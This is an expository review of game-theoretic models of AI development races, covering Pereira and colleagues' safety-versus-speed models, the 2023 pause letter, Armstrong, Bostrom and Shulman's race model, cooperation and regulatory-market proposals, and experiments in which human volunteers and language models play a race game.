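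They suggest that this would work much better in a long race than in a short one, because public contracts add to a developer's income, not to the prize. In the long race with the paper's figures, contracts worth an extra 1 per step to safe developers would cover the cost of precautions, and safe work would then pay at any setback risk. At low risks, this would be over-regulation by the model's standard, at public expense. In the short race above, the contracts would have to be worth about 20 per step, as much as the fine. So tenders are a sensible tool for hospital software but a weak one for the race to build the most advanced systems.

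The essay comes closest to the team's work on commitments in a passage on why ethics is still needed alongside law. Pereira writes that ethics can cover matters the law does not reach and anticipate later legislation. He also lists the greater effectiveness "of obligations arising from voluntary acceptance" (in translation). He doesn't mention punishing cheats, which commitments depend on in the models. A public contract could provide a punishment, since the state can cancel it. A company that disliked the conditions could decline to bid, much as a developer in the models may refuse to commit.

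### The 2023 call for a pause

A month after that essay, Pereira signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a Future of Life Institute open letter that proposed a much more drastic measure. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Machine Learning Times' *Breaking News*, a newsletter that reprinted early signatures, lists Pereira, Han and Lenaerts, so at least three of the four people behind the original race model signed. In June, Ensino Magazine introduced Pereira as a signatory and reported his complaint that the leading countries had done little to regulate AI.

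Antunes mentions that Pereira had already joined a similar appeal in April 2018, when he was one of 56 academics who called for a boycott of a South Korean university over its work on autonomous weapons. A boycott is close to punishment in the models, because those who take part give up their own collaboration to hold back someone else.

Signing the letter did not contradict, in scope, the warning against one rule for all AI races. The signatories asked for a halt only to the most powerful systems and said expressly that they did not want a pause in AI development generally. They described the laboratories as caught in an "out-of-control race". Companies had only just begun to sell chatbots, so their income was small compared with the prize they hoped for, which makes a race short in the paper's terms. A pause for this one race therefore fits the advice to regulate short races first. But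 the letter doesn't mention the race models, so this connection is an inference, and Pereira is not known to have made it.

The terms of the pause are also consistent with the models. It was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", so no developer would have to hold back alone. Governments would step in if the companies could not agree, providing the enforcement that voluntary promises lack. But developers could not refuse a moratorium, as they can the commitments in the team's models.

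A pause by itself would hardly change a developer's incentive to cut corners. In a short race between two developers, suppose safe work takes 100 steps and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. If both stop for 20 steps, two safe developers need 120 steps and two unsafe ones need about 87. The pause lowers the setback risk above which safety spreads from 0.78 to 0.76, and the risk above which safety is better for the pair from 0.33 to 0.28.

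Any lasting effect would have to come from what people did during the pause. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check them. They also wanted policymakers to set up new regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and make developers liable for harm. In the model's terms, these measures would raise the chance of detection and the penalty. Six months is a short time to put them in place. Pereira had thought that giving machines a morality would take decades, so the pause would be too short for him to finish his own research programme and makes sense for him only as a way to get rules for companies in place.

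The letter conflicts with Pereira's papers over what to do when nobody knows the risk. Pereira and his co-authors had preferred rewards to sanctions in that case. The letter's signatories did not claim to know the danger, but said that no one could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the new systems, and that developers should build powerful ones only once they were confident of the effects. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Pereira and his co-authors, who worried about over-regulation, had put much of it on the regulator.

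The letter's position is easier to defend if we count harm to people outside the companies, which the models omit. Suppose that each setback costs the rest of society d times what the developer stood to win. In a short race, unsafe work then raises the total payoff only if

(1 − p_r) − d × p_r > 1/s, that is, when p_r < (1 − 1/s)/(1 + d).

For s = 1.5 and no outside harm, this gives the familiar boundary of 0.33. The boundary falls to 0.17 if society loses as much as the developer stood to win, and to 0.03 if it loses nine times as much. The upper boundary of the dilemma zone does not change, because developers do not bear the harm they do to others. The signatories had such losses in mind, up to the loss of control over civilisation, and losses that large leave almost no innovation zone.

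Pereira's February essay supports the same conclusion. He quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that we should act only in ways compatible with the survival of genuine human life on Earth, and adds that Jonas addressed this principle to public policy, whereas Kant addressed his to the individual. Someone who accepts Jonas's principle will not risk a small chance of catastrophe to get a prize earlier, but averaging payoffs, as the race models do, allows that trade.

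## Comparison with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and other governance researchers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who worried about catastrophe, built a race model before Pereira and his co-authors did. Their paper *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models how careful several teams would be if each wanted to build the first very powerful AI. They wrote it for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. The model measures outcomes by the probability of a disaster, so it has no equivalent of over-regulation.

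### How the teams choose their precautions

Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise the AI causes a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, for example, the probability of a disaster is 30 per cent, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

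A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 minus the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

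Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. If they know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same safety level, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A small cut in precautions raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added danger matters to the team only if it wins, which is less likely with more rivals, so it has less reason to be careful. The equilibrium safety level is µ/(n × enmity), capped at 1.

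If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, but it must keep its safety level low enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by overtaking it. If two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level as high as 0.8. The runner-up would have to go below 0.4 to overtake it, which would leave it with less than a 40 per cent chance of success. Because it values a rival's success half as much as its own, that is no better for it than the leader's 80 per cent chance. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4, and the probability of a disaster rises from 20 to 60 per cent.

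In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. The most capable team still wins, and less capable teams take fewer precautions. For µ = 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
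| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge all make a disaster more likely here, but there are exceptions. If skill matters much more (µ = 5), enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams then cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others. When skill matters little and enmity is low, a disaster can also be less likely if teams know every team's capability than if they know only their own.

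Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They would also favour lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

### Comparing the two models

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams earn nothing until one of them wins, so the contest resembles Pereira's short race and has no counterpart to his long one. Unlike Han and colleagues, they let teams differ in capability. When capabilities are public, enmity is 1 and µ = 2, the leader is far enough ahead to take every precaution in 25 per cent of races between two teams, but in only 3 per cent of races among five. More competitors make safety harder to sustain in Pereira's model too.

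Pereira and his co-authors replaced rational teams with developers who imitate success, but this matters less than it might seem. In their short race with two developers and s = 1.5, unsafe work by both is always a Nash equilibrium, because a safe developer gets almost nothing against an unsafe rival. Safe work by both is also an equilibrium when the setback risk is above 0.67, while imitators become safe only above 0.78. Between those figures, two rational developers who trusted each other could stay safe where imitators would not. Even above 0.78, two rational developers who distrusted each other could both keep working unsafely.

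Enmity has no place in Pereira's model, but the loser of a short race gets nothing, as it would with an enmity of 1. A rule that made the winner hand part of the prize to the loser would have much the same effect as lower enmity. If that part is v, the test of the two sums shows that safety spreads when

p_r > 1 − 1/(s × (3 − 4v)).

For s = 1.5, handing over a quarter of the prize lowers the boundary from 0.78 to 0.67. Handing over half lowers it to 0.33, which removes the dilemma zone. The money has to go to the rival, not to society at large as under the Windfall Clause.

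In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge about capabilities usually increases the danger, whereas conditionally safe developers and punishers in Pereira's models need to know whether their rivals are acting safely. A regulator could in principle accommodate both by publishing whether each laboratory took its precautions while keeping its progress secret. In practice, a safety audit of a new system would probably reveal a good deal about what it can do. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

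### Who bears the damage

A disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model reduces every team's payoff to zero. In the basic model of Han and colleagues, a setback ruins only the developer who cut corners. In an appendix to their paper, safe rivals also lose some or all of their earnings. The damage still falls only on competitors, not on customers or the public.

Sharing the damage in this way changes almost nothing in a short race, because a safe developer who has lost to an unsafe one has little left to lose. In a long race it makes unsafe work more common, since caution no longer protects a developer's income. Han and colleagues conclude that shared risk reduces the need for regulation, because the range in which developers are too careful shrinks and finally disappears.

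That conclusion is an odd result of spreading the damage more widely. It follows because they measure the group's welfare by comparing a population in which everyone is safe with one in which everyone is unsafe, and the second has no safe developers to be hurt. They also keep the risk for two unsafe developers at p_r. If each could cause a separate disaster that ruined both, the two would avoid disaster with probability (1 − p_r)². In a short race, safety would then be better for the pair once p_r exceeded 0.18 instead of 0.33.

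Another assumption is that a safe developer doesn't win the prize even when its unsafe rival suffers a setback, which makes cutting corners look more attractive than it should. This makes sense if a disaster ends the race for everyone, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but not if the setback affects only the unsafe developer. If the safe developer could still win, safety would spread once the risk exceeded (3s − 1)/(3s + 2). For s = 1.5, that threshold is 0.54 instead of 0.78, which would make the dilemma zone less than half as wide.

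Harm to people outside the race has a larger effect in the other direction. If a setback harms them nine times as much as the developer stood to gain, the lower boundary falls to 0.03. The dilemma zone then grows from 44 to 74 per cent of all possible setback risks for two developers, and from 61 to 91 per cent for five.

Even without such harm, the innovation zone includes cases where unsafe development brings little gain for its risk. At a setback risk of 0.3 and s = 1.5, two unsafe developers earn only 5 per cent more per step than two safe ones. Han and colleagues would count this as beneficial innovation, whereas Armstrong and colleagues would report a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

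Pereira, Han and Lenaerts answer that most AI races are not about anything so dangerous. In The Conversation they write that reluctance to regulate AI "may actually be justified", since regulation may deprive people of useful products. A faulty program for placing advertisements mostly hurts the company that made it. If the damage to outsiders is a tenth of what the developer stood to win, the lower boundary falls only from 0.33 to 0.30.

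Outsiders may also gain when a product succeeds. If they gain g times what the developer does and a setback costs them d times as much, unsafe work is better for everyone together when

p_r < (1 − 1/s) × (1 + g)/(1 + g + d).

With g and d both equal to 9, the boundary is 0.18, well above 0.03. A medical program that could save many lives might therefore justify more risk than its maker's profits suggest. This is a good argument for leaving many ordinary products alone, but not for leaving the most advanced systems alone if they could cause a catastrophe, because the possible harm is then far larger than any benefit from having them a little sooner.

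### Cooperation, race rhetoric and private regulators

Ordinary products can injure strangers too. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give the example of Volkswagen, which recalled more than 8,000 cars in 2018 over a brake fault that could have endangered pedestrians and other drivers. They argue that companies spend too little on preventing such harm because they bear little of its cost. Competition makes this worse by rewarding speed. Companies that would all prefer to be careful may therefore need to cooperate.

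According to Askell and colleagues, companies can cooperate on safety more easily if they gain a lot when all of them are careful, lose little if they are careful alone, gain little by exploiting a careful rival, and suffer if nobody is careful. These conditions correspond to the four payoffs in the test of the two sums. In a short race with a prize of 100 per step, s = 1.5 and a setback risk of 0.6, a safe developer earns 50 against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 60 and 30. The safe developer's total is about 40 lower, and a change in any of the four payoffs could help to reduce the difference. Askell and colleagues' fifth condition, trust, has no equivalent in Pereira's model, because its developers imitate others and don't act on what they expect others to do.

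All three worked at OpenAI, which summarised their advice in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). They want companies to correct misconceptions about AI, work together on research, accept more oversight and create incentives to meet safety standards. Unlike Pereira and his co-authors, they don't ask which zone a race is in. They define a company's AI development as responsible if most people would tolerate the risk of harm, regardless of the developers' average payoff.

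Askell and colleagues also doubt that the AI race has a finish line, and suggest it may be a perpetual race in which companies try to stay ahead of each other. This is a problem for the view that long races need regulation less urgently. A lead brings no reward of its own in Pereira's long race, whereas a company in a perpetual race always has a reason to speed up, especially if its rivals are close behind. That reason would be weaker if latecomers could cheaply copy the leader, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge is often possible.

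Governments invest in AI for fear of missing out, and the resulting talk of a race can make everyone more anxious to compete. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, cites Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) on this point. In Pereira's model, at a setback risk of 0.6, careful developers prevail in a long race and unsafe ones in a short race. Developers who wrongly believed that the milestone was near might therefore cut corners when they would otherwise have been careful. A regulator who publicly declared a race to be short could encourage that belief.

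Han later extended the race model without Pereira. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies regulatory markets, which Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed in 2019. Under their proposal, a government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI company must hire one of these regulators to show that it meets the targets. In the model, a regulator can invest in good inspection, at a net cost of 1 per company, or do almost nothing. Companies see which it has chosen, and some work safely only if the inspection is good.

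Bova and colleagues warn against paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Good inspection deters unsafe work, so the regulator soon has nobody left to catch and loses 1 on every company. It then stops investing, and the companies return to unsafe work. Bova and colleagues would instead pay regulators unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. If the government discovers every such failure, a payment of slightly more than 1 per company makes good inspection worthwhile.

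They share Pereira's concern about over-regulation and advise against making the payments too generous, but make an exception for AI that could greatly harm outsiders. They find that a regulatory market balances safety and innovation better than direct government regulation when the risk is uncertain. However, the model assigns each company a regulator. If companies could choose, they would have a reason to hire the most lenient one, and the government would have to detect this too.

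### Testing the race on people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, mention newer models of races between countries, including those of Polborn (2025) and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), in which competition can again lead to too little safety. There is much less evidence of how people behave in such a race, so Fernández Domingos and Han paired volunteers online as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

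In each round, the players chose between safe work, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe work, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 points, worth £2. A winner who had always worked unsafely then had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. The risk was proportionately lower for a winner who had worked unsafely only some of the time.

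Players often worked unsafely even in the 90 per cent group, where two players who were always unsafe would earn about 7 points each on average over the expected nine rounds, compared with 59 each for two who were always safe. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. A player's taste for gambling did not predict unsafe choices either. The regressions and the fitted model suggest that the 10 per cent group, which they added later, was somewhat less careful than the others, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

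In Pereira's short race, a risk of 0.6 falls in the dilemma zone and a risk of 0.9 in the compliance zone, so players should be more careful at 0.9, but the volunteers were not. However, they were playing for very little money. The prize also came to only about 11 points per round, compared with a market worth 4, so the race was not clearly a short one.

Players responded more to each other. If a player's rival had just worked unsafely, the odds that the player would do so next were about 2.3 times as high. In the researchers' preplanned analysis, which allows for some pairs being less careful throughout, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players were safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of unsafe work by about a quarter, but this was barely significant,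 and only when the analysis accounted for the player's first move. After a round in which the player had worked unsafely, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han add a strategy that Pereira's race papers leave out, in which a player starts unsafely and then copies the rival. In their standard simulations, always-unsafe players prevail when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, players using the new strategy prevail at 60 per cent, and conditionally safe players prevail at 90 per cent. The simulations fit the volunteers' behaviour best when simulated players are 200 times less sensitive to differences in earnings than in the standard case, so that they choose whom to copy almost at random. The fit therefore gives little support to the assumption behind all the team's models that developers imitate whoever earns most.

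In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Han and Fernández Domingos, had seven language models play the same game in races of two to five players. They first asked each model 41 questions to check that it understood the game. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its potential earnings. Models that worked unsafely at similar rates responded differently to their rivals and to being ahead or behind.

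In Pham and colleagues' races between language models, unsafe work did not increase steadily with the number of players, although both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Pereira's suggest it would. But Pham and colleagues also found that supplying the correct arithmetic or relabelling the two choices could change what a language model did next, even though the game was the same. Until that problem is solved, such races are a poor test of either theory.
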